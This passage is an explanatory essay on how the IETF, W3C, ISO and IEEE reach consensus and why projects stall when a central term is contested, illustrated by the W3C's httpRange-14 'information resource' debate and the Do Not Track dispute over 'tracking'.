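# Why consensus standardization stalls when technical terms are contested

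## How standards bodies reach consensus, and what makes a term contested

A technical standard is a document that specifies how a product, protocol or process should work, so that products from different makers work together or meet the same requirements. Governments write some standards, but committees of engineers and company staff write most internet and computing standards, and they decide by consensus. Their work can stall when they cannot agree on what a central term means. In 2011, for example, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the Web, set up a group to standardise Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track the user. Privacy advocates, browser makers and advertising companies spent years disputing what "tracking" covered, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 without making either of its documents a standard.

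Three bodies besides the W3C matter here. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry email and Web traffic. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies and shares its rules with a sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the Wi-Fi standards, among many others. In their joint rules, ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of those concerned, after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments, and add that it need not mean unanimity. This definition leaves open whose opposition is important and who judges whether it has lasted, and the four bodies settle those points differently.

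### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a mailing list and take part, so there is no defined group of people entitled to vote. Instead, the chair of a working group, the committee that drafts a standard, decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus". The current rule is in *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998), also known as RFC 2418. Under this rule the "dominant view" of the group prevails, 51 per cent support is not enough, and 99 per cent is "better than rough". A successor with the same title (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026) was still a draft in August 2026.

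Those percentages encouraged people to count heads, but in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) argued that consensus depends on how the group has dealt with objections. The group must consider each objection and give a reasoned answer, but it need not change the draft to satisfy the objector. If a hundred people declare a protocol ready but nobody answers five others who warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus. Conversely, a handful of experts might settle on a well-understood algorithm, only for one who prefers another to recruit a hundred colleagues to write in for it. If the chair asks each newcomer for further information and none replies, the chair may declare rough consensus for the original algorithm despite all hundred objections.

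RFC 7282 is advisory. In August 2026, *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) proposed making most of it official practice. Under the draft, an objection stops blocking a decision once the group has changed the proposal to meet it, the objector has dropped it, or the chair has found that it does not address the proposal's merits or that the alternatives are worse. Otherwise, the group has no consensus. The chair must give reasons, and anyone may appeal.

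This procedure works better for claims that engineers can test, such as "the protocol will congest the network", than for arguments over a definition. If a chair asks what would go wrong under a proposed definition, the answer is often that nothing would break, but the wording would classify some party's conduct unfavorably.

### Formal Objections at the W3C

On paper, the W3C's test is the strictest of the four. W3C (2023) defined consensus as support from a substantial number of people with no sustained objection from anybody in the group, so a single holdout can prevent it. Once the group has given the objection due consideration, however, the chair may record a decision with dissent. If discussion and compromise have both failed, the chair may call a vote, with one vote for each organisation. The W3C also asks groups to prefer the proposal with the weakest objections over one that most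 people like but a few strongly oppose. A revision of these rules took effect on 18 August 2025, and the W3C's list of changes included none to the definition of consensus.

A dissenter or any outsider can escalate by registering a Formal Objection. W3C staff then have up to 90 days to mediate. If they fail, they must start forming a Council, drawn from the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group (the W3C's panel on the design of the Web), which should convene within 45 days. If the Council has not reached a conclusion after another 45 days, its chair must report the delay to the membership. These periods total 180 days, and no final deadline follows. While the objection is open, staff may not approve the document's move to its next stage.

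One person can therefore delay a specification for about half a year, but not permanently, because the Council can overrule the objection, by simple majority if necessary. According to W3C guidance, the objector has the burden of persuasion and should avoid vague complaints such as "this is bad for privacy". In the decisions that W3C has indexed, the Council overruled an objection to how a digital credentials specification relied on an ISO/IEC document, and upheld an objection to retiring a standard for making devices vibrate.

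### Ballots at ISO and the IEEE

ISO's voters are national standards bodies. Those that commit to working actively on a committee's projects are its participating members, or P-members. While the committee is drafting, its chair and secretariat judge consensus by the definition quoted above. According to ISO/IEC, opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it and voices it in minuted meetings. Even sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may register it and proceed if it cannot.

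Nottingham and Resnick write that an IETF chair may override an objection that is both maintained and well founded, whereas a body applying ISO's definition would find no consensus. The gap looks smaller in practice, given the latitude that the 2026 rules leave to committee leaders.

At later stages, ballots replace judgement. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without a technical reason. The second condition is usually harder to meet. Suppose 30 countries vote, all of them P-members, with 20 in favour and 10 against. The draft meets the two-thirds test but fails because a third of the votes are against. It would need 23 votes in favour to pass.

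The IEEE Standards Association forms a balloting group of people or organisations with an interest in a draft standard. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, abstentions must make up less than 30 per cent of the returned ballots, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be yes. The drafters must try to resolve negative comments and send the unresolved ones back to the whole group, so that others can change their votes. IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Wi-Fi and Ethernet, also requires 75 per cent approval for technical motions in its working groups. A minority of just over a quarter can therefore block a choice between two designs indefinitely, and the chair cannot decide, as an IETF chair could, that the group has answered the minority's objections.

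### How long an ISO standard takes

An ISO project passes through fixed stages, and the rules set a time for most of them.

| Stage | Document | Time allowed | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | 24 months at most | A formal proposal, or cancellation |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of voting P-members approve, and at least four or five name experts |
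| Preparatory | Working draft | No separate limit | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each round of comments | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week ballot | The same vote |
| Publication | International Standard | 6 weeks | Publication |

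Until 5 October 2026, ISO committees chose a standard track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. Rossi (2026), ISO's director for standardisation policy, announced the end of those tracks in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Every project now has 36 months from entering the work programme to reach the approval stage, and must reach the enquiry stage at least six months before that limit. ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that misses either deadline. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

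An argument over a word can delay a standard by months. A committee draft goes out for at least eight weeks, the secretariat has four more to compile the comments, and if a meeting then fails to agree, the next draft is due within twelve. That adds up to 24 weeks, not counting the wait for the meeting. At most five such rounds fit in the 30 months before the enquiry stage, and the committee must also write its first draft in that time. For comparison with AI, GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading public model in December 2023, 36 months before December 2026.

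### Four kinds of dispute over a word

Most unclear words cause no trouble because an editor proposes a definition and nobody objects. A term becomes contested when it is central to the standard and participants use it with different meanings that they will not give up.

Participants hold on to their preferred definitions because a definition decides who complies. Under W3C rules, a change is substantive, not editorial, if it clears up an ambiguity so that a product whose status was unclear now clearly does or does not conform. Nottingham and Resnick, however, advise chairs to treat the naming of protocol elements as an editorial matter, which they can settle after consultation without a finding of consensus. A group can therefore rename a disputed thing fairly easily, but has to go through the full procedure to redefine it.

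Disputes over words come in four kinds, though a single quarrel may mix several of them.

- A vague boundary: everyone agrees that a phone call is "real-time" communication and a letter is not, but nobody can say at how many milliseconds of delay the word stops applying.
- One word for two things: to some engineers a "megabyte" is 1,000,000 bytes, and to others it is 1,048,576.
- A word that carries a value judgement: to call a lending algorithm "fair" is to approve of it, so lenders and rejected applicants both want the word on their side.
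- Agreement on the word but not on how to measure it: "battery life" means the hours a laptop runs on one charge, but the figure depends on how bright the screen is and what the laptop is doing.

Different kinds of dispute over a term need different remedies. A vague boundary needs a cut-off, which may be arbitrary as long as everyone uses it. If a word has two meanings, one of them needs a new word. A dispute over measurement needs an operational definition, which is a test procedure for deciding whether something falls under the term. None of these remedies settles a dispute over a value judgement. A committee can define "fair" by a formula, but people the formula disadvantages will object that it measures something other than fairness.

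The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of such words in 1956, in a paper called *Essentially Contested Concepts*. These are concepts whose proper use, Gallie wrote, "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie's examples included art, democracy and social justice, and the paper set out seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive: it credits something with a valued achievement.
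2. The achievement is complex, with several parts.
3. People can rank those parts differently and so describe the achievement in rival ways.
4. The concept is open, in that circumstances can change it in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and defends its own against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is at least plausible that their competition keeps that original achievement alive or develops it.

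Of the four kinds of dispute, only disputes over value judgements fit the conditions. The first condition excludes "megabyte" and "real-time", since nobody is praised for meeting either description. Measurement disputes usually don't fit either, but when a quality has several parts, as safety does, choosing a test also ranks those parts, so an argument that seems to be about method can be about values.

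One objection to Gallie is that people who apply a word by different criteria may have different concepts and be talking past one another, as the two camps do over "megabyte". Gallie replies that the shared exemplar, his sixth condition, makes it one concept, and that without it the word is merely confused. This condition is hard for technical terms to meet. Democrats of every sort can point to a common tradition of popular revolt against inequality, but it is much less clear what the common exemplar would be for "fair" in a lending standard. Many value-laden terms in standards probably meet the first five conditions but not the last two. Even so, Gallie's point that both sides can argue reasonably and in good faith without ever converging matters for committees whose rules assume that discussion will gradually overcome objections.

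### A stall is not the same as a slow project

Standards take years even when nobody disagrees about anything important. Ballots have fixed lengths, editors have other jobs, and the W3C wants evidence that independent programmers have made a specification work, which takes time to gather. ISO does not count the time laboratories spend comparing test results toward its 36-month schedule. These delays differ from a stall, in which a draft cannot advance because the group has neither resolved an objection nor overruled it.

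A standards project has stalled when the same objection comes back after every revision and extra meetings produce only more statements of it. Resnick described polarised groups in which unresolved issues "return again and again to the agenda". In a project that is only slow, each new draft leaves fewer objections open, and more labour would speed it up. A group that deliberately puts off a decision until it has a better proposal has not stalled, and Nottingham and Resnick count deferral among the legitimate outcomes. They warn, though, that a participant who keeps restating a position without engaging with the answers can hold up a group indefinitely, and they advise chairs to judge the objection, not the motive behind it. Economists model such delay as a contest between firms that each stand to gain if their own version is adopted.

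The bodies also differ in how long they let a stall last. ISO automatically cancels a stalled project after four years at most. The IETF has no such cut-off, though it published experimental procedures for blocked decisions in 2004 as RFC 3929. W3C working group charters have end dates, but staff can extend them.

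## W3C, from 2002: what is an "information resource"?

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) is a standing panel, so it had no charter end date to force an end to its debates. From 2002 it spent more than ten years debating whether a web address can name a dog or only a document about the dog. Participants called the dispute httpRange-14, after its entry in the TAG's issues list. The debate came to center on the term "information resource". The TAG defined the term in 2004 and based a rule on it in 2005, but its members did not agree on what followed from calling something an information resource.

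### Why data publishers needed an answer

On the ordinary Web, the question hardly arises. A browser sends a server a GET request for an address, the server returns a numeric status code and usually a page, and the reader can tell the page from the thing it describes. The question became a problem with the Semantic Web, the W3C's project for publishing facts that software can combine. Its language, RDF, breaks each fact into a subject, a property and a value, and uses web addresses (URIs, in the standards) as names. In the standards, a "resource" is whatever a URI identifies.

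Suppose a kennel has a page about a dog called Rex, at an address ending in `/rex`. One database records that `/rex` weighs 30 kilograms, and another records that Alice wrote `/rex` in 2019. Software that merges the two will infer that Alice wrote something weighing 30 kilograms.

Licences raise the same problem with more practical consequences. In 2012 Jeni Tennison, a TAG member, gave the example of an out-of-copyright book whose address returns only catalogue data, which has a stricter licence. A program that finds an open licence attached to the address cannot determine whether it may copy the catalogue data.

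### Documents only, or anything?

Tim Berners-Lee (2002), the inventor of the Web and then director of the W3C, raised the issue on 19 March 2002, arguing that http addresses without a "#" should refer to "documents, not cars". The TAG accepted the issue six days later (Jacobs 2002). That day Dan Connolly (2002), another TAG member, replied that most people seemed to think such addresses could already refer to cars, and asked, "Does anybody agree with TimBL?"

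The "#" matters because a browser removes it and the fragment identifier that follows, then contacts the server. A publisher can therefore use `/rex#dog` for the dog and `/rex` for the page. Berners-Lee accepted that addresses with a fragment could name anything. Roy Fielding, a co-author of the HTTP specification, called the distinction artificial in a message that Berners-Lee answered on 20 March.

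*What do HTTP URIs Identify?* (2002) makes the fullest case that web addresses identify documents. Berners-Lee wrote the essay because he was in a minority on the TAG. He argued that a link works because whoever follows it gets essentially the same information as whoever made it. If someone emails a friend the address of a picture of a car to show that it is a Toyota, and the friend opens it to find a table of the car's weight and length, the link has failed, even though the picture and the table concern the same car. An address must therefore consistently identify a body of information, not the thing the information is about. Metadata systems already used addresses in this way. If an address could also mean its page's subject, a reader recommending a page on the Vietnam War would have to make clear that the recommendation was for the page and not the war.

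The best argument on the other side was that an HTTP server sends only a "representation" of a resource, never the resource itself, so an address could name a car even though a server cannot send one. Norman Walsh of Sun Microsystems, also on the TAG, had one address for a picture of himself and another for his truck, and could not see why the picture was any more of a document than the truck. Aaron Swartz pointed to ordinary usage, in which people asked who a home page address was and others answered with the person's name. Since browsers and servers worked without knowing what an address named, Connolly thought Berners-Lee had to justify adding a constraint.

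These arguments apply to different software. Browsers need no rule, but programs that merge facts must be able to refer to a page separately from its subject. That requirement does not show that the plain address has to name the page, since the publisher could give the page a second address. Berners-Lee's stronger point was that much existing metadata already treated plain addresses as names for pages.

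The TAG deferred the issue later in 2002 without taking action, and the issues list that Baker (2002) quoted records an objection from Berners-Lee.

### The 2004 definition

The term "information resource" came up again in 2004, as the TAG was finishing *Architecture of the World Wide Web*, the W3C's general account of how the Web works. Under an early draft, any resource with a representation counted as an information resource. Patrick Stickler of Nokia objected that using the word "information" favored one side in httpRange-14. In September Stuart Williams (2004), a TAG member from HP, proposed calling them "web resources", meaning resources with a representation available on the Web. Anyone could check whether one was available by requesting the address. Stickler accepted the change.

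In October, however, the TAG met in Basel and kept the old term with a new definition. Information resources were now resources for which "all of their essential characteristics can be conveyed in a message". Cars and dogs did not qualify, because their essence is not information. Stickler replied that he could convey all the essential characteristics of a mobile phone model or the planet Venus in a message, and that one could still conclude that a dog was an information resource. He suggested "a resource which constitutes a body of information" instead.

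The TAG kept its own wording. Williams explained that the TAG wanted to define its terms without settling httpRange-14 either way, and later told Stickler that he and others clearly understood what the wording was meant to cover. On the day of the decision, Walsh (2004) told the TAG's mailing list that there was no consensus on whether an address that returned a page must name an information resource, and that he saw no sign that any amount of discussion would produce one. The W3C published the finished document, including the definition, as a standard that December.

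### The test cases

A page on the W3C's wiki, *InformationResource*, listed test cases in the hope that both camps could at least agree on the term. The first six rows below come from that list. Jonathan Rees and Dan Brickley raised the last two in an exchange that Brickley (2007) posted. The right-hand column applies the 2004 definition to each.

| Case | Wiki's answer | What the definition gives |
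|---|---|---|
| A mailing list archive | Yes | Yes: the archive is text, and a message can carry all of it |
| A web page about the Sun | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| A picture of a dog | Yes | Yes for an image file; doubtful for an oil painting |
| A dog | No | No, but only if something essential to a dog escapes every description |
| The Sun | No | No, on the same condition |
| A mailing list | No | Unclear: a message can list the subscribers and the forwarding rule, but cannot forward the mail |
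| The Google News front page | Not listed | Unclear: a response carries the headlines of one moment, but the page exists to give the latest ones |
| *Hamlet* | Not listed | Unclear: a message can carry the script, but not a performance |

The definition works well for digital files, but so would asking "is it a file?" For other things, the answer depends on what counts as essential, and the definition gives no test for that. Rees, who later joined the TAG, complained that it was "not an operational definition" and that he had no idea how to apply it to a given resource. Brickley's other examples included a blank sheet of paper, a human gene and the song "Happy Birthday".

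The boundary was vague, but sharpening it would not have ended the dispute. Stickler opposed Berners-Lee's restriction but agreed that the city of Paris was not an information resource. The two could have classified every case on the wiki the same way. They disagreed about whether an address that returned a page could name the city.

### The 2005 rule and its two readings

The TAG reached a decision at a meeting at MIT in June 2005, which Fielding (2005) announced as "a reasonable compromise solution". Publishers could use http addresses for anything, provided that they followed a rule about status codes:

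| Server's response to a GET request | What the address names |
|---|---|
| 2xx (success) | An information resource |
| 303 (See Other: a redirect to another address) | Possibly anything |
| 4xx (an error, such as "not found") | Unknown |

Under this rule the kennel can use `/rex` for the dog if its server redirects with a 303 to, say, `/rex-page`, which returns 200, the usual success code. The dog and the page then have separate names. Fielding's side gained the principle that a plain address could name a car, and Berners-Lee's side gained an exception for addresses that returned a page directly. Berners-Lee later added a note to his essay saying that the compromise worked quite well.

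However, members with opposite views could vote for the first rule because its central term, "information resource", still had two readings. If some things are by nature information and others are not, the rule forbids a server to answer 200 for a URI that identifies a dog. But Stickler had warned in 2004 that the definition could cover anything with a representation. On that reading the rule forbids nothing, because anything that returns a page is an information resource.

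Pat Hayes, a logician who had worked on the formal semantics of RDF, asked Connolly to explain the resolution without using the words "information resource". Connolly (2010) answered that he did not see how that was possible, because the resolution held only that resources with representations are information resources, "whatever that means". He called it "a paper consensus", a decision that papers over the substance of the issue, and recalled being too worn out even to abstain. Fielding wrote in 2007 that HTTP had no information resources, just as there was no spoon in the film *The Matrix*. Rees (2011) went through the records but could not find out how Berners-Lee had won over the members who had resisted him, and found no new insight in the debate since March 2002.

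Contradictions appeared within days. On 28 June 2005 Connolly pointed out that an address intended for a person called Mark seemed to return 200, so readers would infer that Mark was an information resource. Stickler (2005) replied that the rule should therefore be a best practice, not an architectural requirement. People working on Topic Maps, a separate ISO standard for organising knowledge, also saw a conflict, because their guidelines identified a subject by the address of a page describing it, and such a page returns 200. Steve Pepper pointed this out in a message that Garshol (2005) answered.

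Berners-Lee (2011) asked everyone to stop arguing over what an information resource was. In his view, the important thing was that a 200 response carries the content of the document at the requested address. He openly stated what his side had wanted from the start, and the people who wanted URIs for dogs to return 200 responses could not accept it.

### The 2012 call for proposals

People who followed the rule found it inconvenient. A 303 response makes the client send a second request, HTTP 1.1 did not let clients cache the redirect, and many publishers lacked the access needed to configure their servers to send it. The TAG opened a new issue in 2007 to reconsider the method. According to the history in W3C's *ISSUE-57*, by March 2011 some publishers felt they had little choice but to return 200 anyway.

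On 29 February 2012 Rees, on the TAG's behalf, invited the public to propose changes. "Community consensus has not held very well," Rees (2012) admitted in the *Call for proposals to amend the "httpRange-14 resolution"*. Proposals were due within a month, could ask for anything from keeping the resolution unchanged to withdrawing it, and were to avoid arguing about terminology.

Tennison (2012) submitted a proposal with Leigh Dodds, Dave Reynolds and Ian Davis under which a 200 response would no longer imply that the address identified an information resource. A publisher who needed to distinguish a thing from the page about it could add a "describedby" link to a separate page. The proposal reflected existing practice, since many sites already used plain addresses for people and books. They conceded that where an address named a thing but returned a page directly, the page would have no address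 of its own, so nobody could attach a licence to it. Rees drafted the case for no change, arguing that "rocking the boat at this late stage" was unlikely to be productive.

Some TAG members wanted to drop the subject. Larry Masinter of Adobe asked for that option in March because he did not think things were converging, according to minutes from W3C (2012). In April he called the 2005 resolution historical and not binding. Ashok Malhotra (2012) of Oracle disagreed, since people were using it and the TAG had nothing better to recommend. After a meeting that month, the TAG decided to tabulate how each type of proposal would affect the sender of an address, its receiver and the server behind it. In October it assigned Rees to draft its reply to the public by 1 July 2013. W3C's *ACTION-749* (2012), the tracker entry for that task, is still marked "open".

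Commercial rivalry does not explain the delay, because little money was at stake. The resolution was advice, with no certificate or legal duty attached, and following it took an extra request and some server configuration. HP, Sun, Nokia, Adobe and Oracle employed people who took part, but these participants argued about logic, usage and deployment, not products or market share. In March 2012 Dodds asked which applications relied on the rule, having heard of about two. Berners-Lee (2012) replied that his own software had it built in and would need re-engineering.

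Low stakes may even have prolonged the dispute, since nobody lost a sale while the TAG was undecided. Tennison observed that most web developers ignore a standard they find impractical, whereas people who publish linked data (RDF facts that link to one another across sites) feel an ethical duty to follow it. The publishers therefore kept arguing about a rule that everyone else could ignore, and by Tennison's count the subject came up again about every nine months.

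### What publishers do now

The 2012 process did produce a guide, which avoided the disputed term. *URLs in Data Primer* (Tennison, 2013) started by noting that data containing an address sometimes describes the content found there and sometimes the person or farm that the content is about. *URIs in data* (2013), a conference paper by Henry Thompson, Rees and Tennison, took no position on the terminology because consensus seemed unlikely. It proposed that the documentation for each property specify whether the property describes the content or the thing the content is about. A property such as "magnitude", attached to the address of a page about an earthquake, would always give the magnitude of the earthquake, and nobody would need to decide what the address named.

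Sean Palmer (2014) pointed out a weakness in the method. RDF has a general-purpose property for stating that two names refer to the same thing. If a publisher uses it to link two pages about one earthquake, software will treat the pages as identical and mix up their authors, dates and licences. In the same exchange, Rees said the proposal had not had much uptake and that Berners-Lee was instead seeking a new HTTP success code for a response that describes a thing. He had suggested such a code, numbered 209, in his 2011 message, but it never became a standard.

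Several conventions now coexist. Wikidata and DBpedia, two large public databases, give each thing a plain address and answer requests for it with a 303. The IETF's current HTTP specification, from 2022, describes 303 in much the way the TAG did, but treats what can have a representation as outside its scope. Other publishers use fragment identifiers, as in the W3C's core RDF vocabulary and the address Berners-Lee uses for himself as a person, which ends in "#i". Some publishers see no need for either convention. In 2016 Jeremy Tandy, discussing W3C advice on geographical data, noted that a height recorded for the Eddystone Lighthouse obviously belongs to the lighthouse and not to its record.

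Commercial websites mostly follow schema.org, a vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011 for labelling facts inside web pages. The page returns 200 and contains a block of data about a book, for example. One property can link the book to the page that describes it, and another can link it to a reference page, such as a Wikipedia article, to show which book is meant. The address identifies the book only indirectly, much as an email address can identify a person. Berners-Lee had accepted that kind of identification in his 2002 essay. A publisher who offers the book and the page under different licences can describe each in its own block.

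## W3C, 2011 to 2019: what does "tracking" mean in Do Not Track?

More money depended on the meaning of "tracking" than on that of "information resource", because advertising companies earned their income from the practice the word described. The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group, which worked on Do Not Track, took more than two years to settle on a definition and kept it for five more, but too few websites adopted the rules based on it.

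### How the signal works

A browser sends a few lines of text, called headers, with each request for a page. When a user turns on Do Not Track, the browser adds the line `DNT: 1`, which expresses a preference not to be tracked on that request. W3C's final text on the signal, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines `DNT: 0` as a preference to allow tracking and says that a browser should send neither line if its user has made no choice. Browser makers needed little code to support the signal, which Mozilla put at 13 lines.

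The browser also sends the header to companies the user has not knowingly visited. A newspaper's page usually includes material from advertising networks and audience-measurement firms, and the browser contacts each of them while it loads the page. The group called the newspaper the first party and the others third parties. A third party can store a cookie, a small piece of data that holds an identifying number, in the browser. An advertising network that supplies thousands of sites can read that number on all of them and build a history of what the browser's user has viewed there.

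The `DNT: 1` signal expresses a user's preference but does not specify what a server must do in response. The group therefore planned *Tracking Preference Expression* to define the signal and *Tracking Compliance and Scope* to set out the duties of a site that received it. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* allowed the signal to reach Proposed Recommendation, the last stage before a finished standard, "only with consensus on the associated Definitions and Compliance". Without that clause, the W3C might have standardised a signal that required nothing of sites, but the clause also meant that anyone who blocked agreement on the signal's meaning blocked the signal itself.

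Browsers let users tell websites not to track them before anyone had agreed what that meant. According to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), ten consumer groups called in 2007 for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the US Do Not Call list for telephone marketing, and browsers began to offer a Do Not Track feature in late 2010. Almost a hundred people came to a workshop at Princeton in April 2011, and the working group first met that September.

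### ISSUE-5 and the readings on offer

On 21 September 2011, the first day of that meeting, the group opened ISSUE-5, recorded in W3C's *What is the definition of tracking?* (2011). According to the entry, some people took tracking to mean following everything a user does, including a shop's record of clicks on its own pages, while others took it to mean following a user between sites with different brands. The entry included the question "Which is it?", and the answers eventually filled more than 220 emails.

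In October 2011 Brett Error, who came from the web analytics business, wrote that he had yet to find a consumer who would not call it tracking when a single site recorded their movements. He argued that people who turned on Do Not Track would feel cheated if the standard allowed this, so the group should rename it, perhaps to "Respect My Privacy". Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group, wanted to keep the name because browsers already used it, the public debate had been about tracking across companies, and no short label would describe every exception. Mike Zaneis, general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), wrote that the name should not limit the discussion because the browser makers had picked it before the other interests were present (Zaneis, 2011).

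Do Not Track was hard to rename, although renaming is usually easier than redefining. The name already appeared in browser menus and regulators' speeches, and advocates valued it as a promise to users that they could hold companies to.

The group soon agreed that the signal was aimed mainly at third parties, but that left open what a third party could still do after receiving it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Tracking Progress on Do Not Track*, written in the spring of 2012, described one camp that would let third parties collect data only for narrow purposes such as security, and another that would also let them collect it to count, bill for and measure advertisements. These positions became known as Do Not Collect and Do Not Target. In 2013 the advertising side added a third position.

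| Meaning of `DNT: 1` | Who held it | What it would have cost others |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Collect: third parties gather no browsing data beyond what a few narrow purposes need | Consumer groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), European regulators | Advertising networks would have to replace the cookies with which they choose and count ads |
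| Do Not Target: users stop getting ads based on their browsing, but companies may still record it | The advertising industry, until mid-2013 | Users' histories would stay on file, within reach of hackers, subpoenas and governments |
| "Data hygiene": companies delete the addresses of the pages a user visited, but may keep a profile made from them | The advertising industry, from June 2013 | Users would still get ads based on their browsing, and browser makers would have to explain why |

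Advertisers need proof that a network showed the ads they paid for, and the industry's auditing council typically expected networks to keep records for a year. An IAB representative said that US accounting law could require up to seven years. But the council's president told the group that the council had waived its rule for companies that raised privacy concerns. Privacy advocates answered that users who opted out would gain very little if companies kept their full browsing records for years, with only access controls to stop marketing departments from using them.

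In June 2012, the EFF, Mozilla and Stanford participants proposed a compromise that would let advertising networks target groups of at least 1,024 users with similar interests, without being able to single out anyone in a group. Advertising representatives were open to targeting groups, and the minimum size, which the proposers had chosen somewhat arbitrarily, was not the obstacle. But they would not give up unique identifiers, and their technical experts called a change of system a non-starter.

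The FTC was also pressing for a result. In March 2012 it called for a system that would let users opt out of most data collection as well as stop targeted ads. It indicated that it would support legislation if the system included no element of Do Not Collect. That October the group published a compliance draft that W3C (2012) described as "a snapshot of live discussions".

### Browsers that switched the signal on

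At the end of May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user turned it off. A header set by the manufacturer no longer shows what the user wants, and advertisers said they would not treat it as the user's choice. In June the group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. In an invented example in the final text, a person who installs a browser called SuperFred has expressed no preference, but a person who picks one called SuperDoNotTrack might have.

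This rule was hard to enforce, because a server cannot tell who set the header. Anti-virus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers could all insert it. In 2012 Roy Fielding, who worked for Adobe and co-edited the signal document, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache server software ignore the header from Internet Explorer 10. A year later, there was still disagreement over whether a site could lawfully disregard a browser that broke the rule and still claim to comply.

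The default mattered because it determined how many people would opt out. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade associations, already ran its own opt-out from targeted ads. Brookman counted fewer than 2 million people using it in April 2013, out of more than 300 million in the United States. When under 1 per cent of people opt out, it costs an advertising network almost nothing. At a White House event in February 2012, the DAA had promised to start work on honouring browser signals under its own rules, and expected to finish within nine months.

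In July 2013 Zaneis told the group that IAB members were seeing the signal from 20 to 25 per cent of their users and expected it to approach 50 per cent soon. Zaneis said the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable" with so many users sending it. Shane Wiley of Yahoo thought the rate might even pass 80 per cent. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for a study to support the forecasts, but nobody produced one, and the chairs found the extent of the problem unclear.

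This sequence is good evidence that interests were driving the definition. The industry's lawyer attributed its change of position to the number of people who had turned the setting on, not to a new understanding of "tracking". *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), by the law firm Perkins Coie, also linked the industry's new text to the rising rates. Although advertisers complained chiefly about signals that users had not chosen, their proposed text treated those signals the same way as the draft it was meant to replace.

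### The July 2013 decision

The W3C brought in Peter Swire, a law professor and privacy expert, as co-chair in November 2012. On 10 June 2013 Swire circulated a single text, the June Draft, to replace one that listed several options for each disputed point. On 26 June the DAA and its allies submitted a rival draft. The chairs asked the group which of the two to use as the base for further work.

The June Draft defined tracking broadly. A company tracked someone if, after a request was complete, it kept or used records that it could associate with a particular user, browser or device. Other parts of the draft permitted certain uses, which narrowed the definition's effect. The industry's definition covered only a user's browsing activity, meaning the domains or addresses visited "across non-affiliated websites", and only while that activity was linked to a user or device.

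Wiley explained to the group that this would allow a network to watch a user's browsing, turn it into scores, and delete the addresses. Cookie number 1234 might then have a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers, and the network could use those scores to choose ads. Since the addresses were gone, none of this would count as tracking, even if the user had sent `DNT: 1`. Rob van Eijk, who represented the European Union's data protection authorities, pointed out that the practice would not need permission under the standard, because the standard would not cover it.

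Some industry participants objected too. Chris Pedigo of the Online Publishers Association wrote that consumers who had turned on the setting would not expect targeted ads to continue. David Singer of Apple found the definition too loose and a departure from the group's direction. Wiley, for his part, called the June Draft's definition overly broad and hard to interpret, and Fielding said that it matched nothing the group had discussed since its first meeting.

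The chairs, Swire and Matthias Schunter of Intel, received 27 formal comments by the deadline of 12 July. They chose the June Draft on 15 July and published their reasons the next day. Under five criteria that Swire had put to the group in February, with little objection, the result had to be a W3C standard, fit the charter, change the status quo significantly, reduce tracking in a way that could be explained to users, and win adoption. In the chairs' view, the industry's text failed because the signal would not have changed either targeting or collection. Supporters of the industry's text replied that advertising companies would adopt it and would not adopt the June Draft. The W3C memorandum acknowledged that significant change and wide adoption might conflict, but the chairs had no way to obtain both. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which sent the signal, backed the June Draft, while most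 of the companies that would have to obey the signal opposed the draft.

It is unclear whether this was the group's decision or the chairs'. Wiley (2013) argued that the industry's text had drawn fewer objections, since industry had objected only to the June Draft while advocates had objected to both texts. The count is correct, but it gives equal weight to different kinds of objection. Advocates wanted a stronger June Draft, whereas they rejected the industry's text outright. W3C staff defended the outcome in *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* on the ground that "consensus does not mean unanimity".

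The chairs also refused to consider further amendments that merely restated the industry's text on tracking, collection, identifiers and de-identification. Fielding objected that the group had only picked a starting document and had not approved its contents, and that the chairs could not rule out wording on ISSUE-5, the definition of tracking, before the group had decided it. He wanted to settle that definition before any of the rules that depended on it.

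### The departures

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had pressed for strict limits on collection, resigned at the end of July 2013. By his count, the group had held 10 in-person meetings and 78 conference calls and exchanged 7,148 emails. It had been due to issue its last call, the final invitation to object before a draft moves on, in January 2012, and was 18 months behind. At least 23 contested issues were still open on the June Draft alone.

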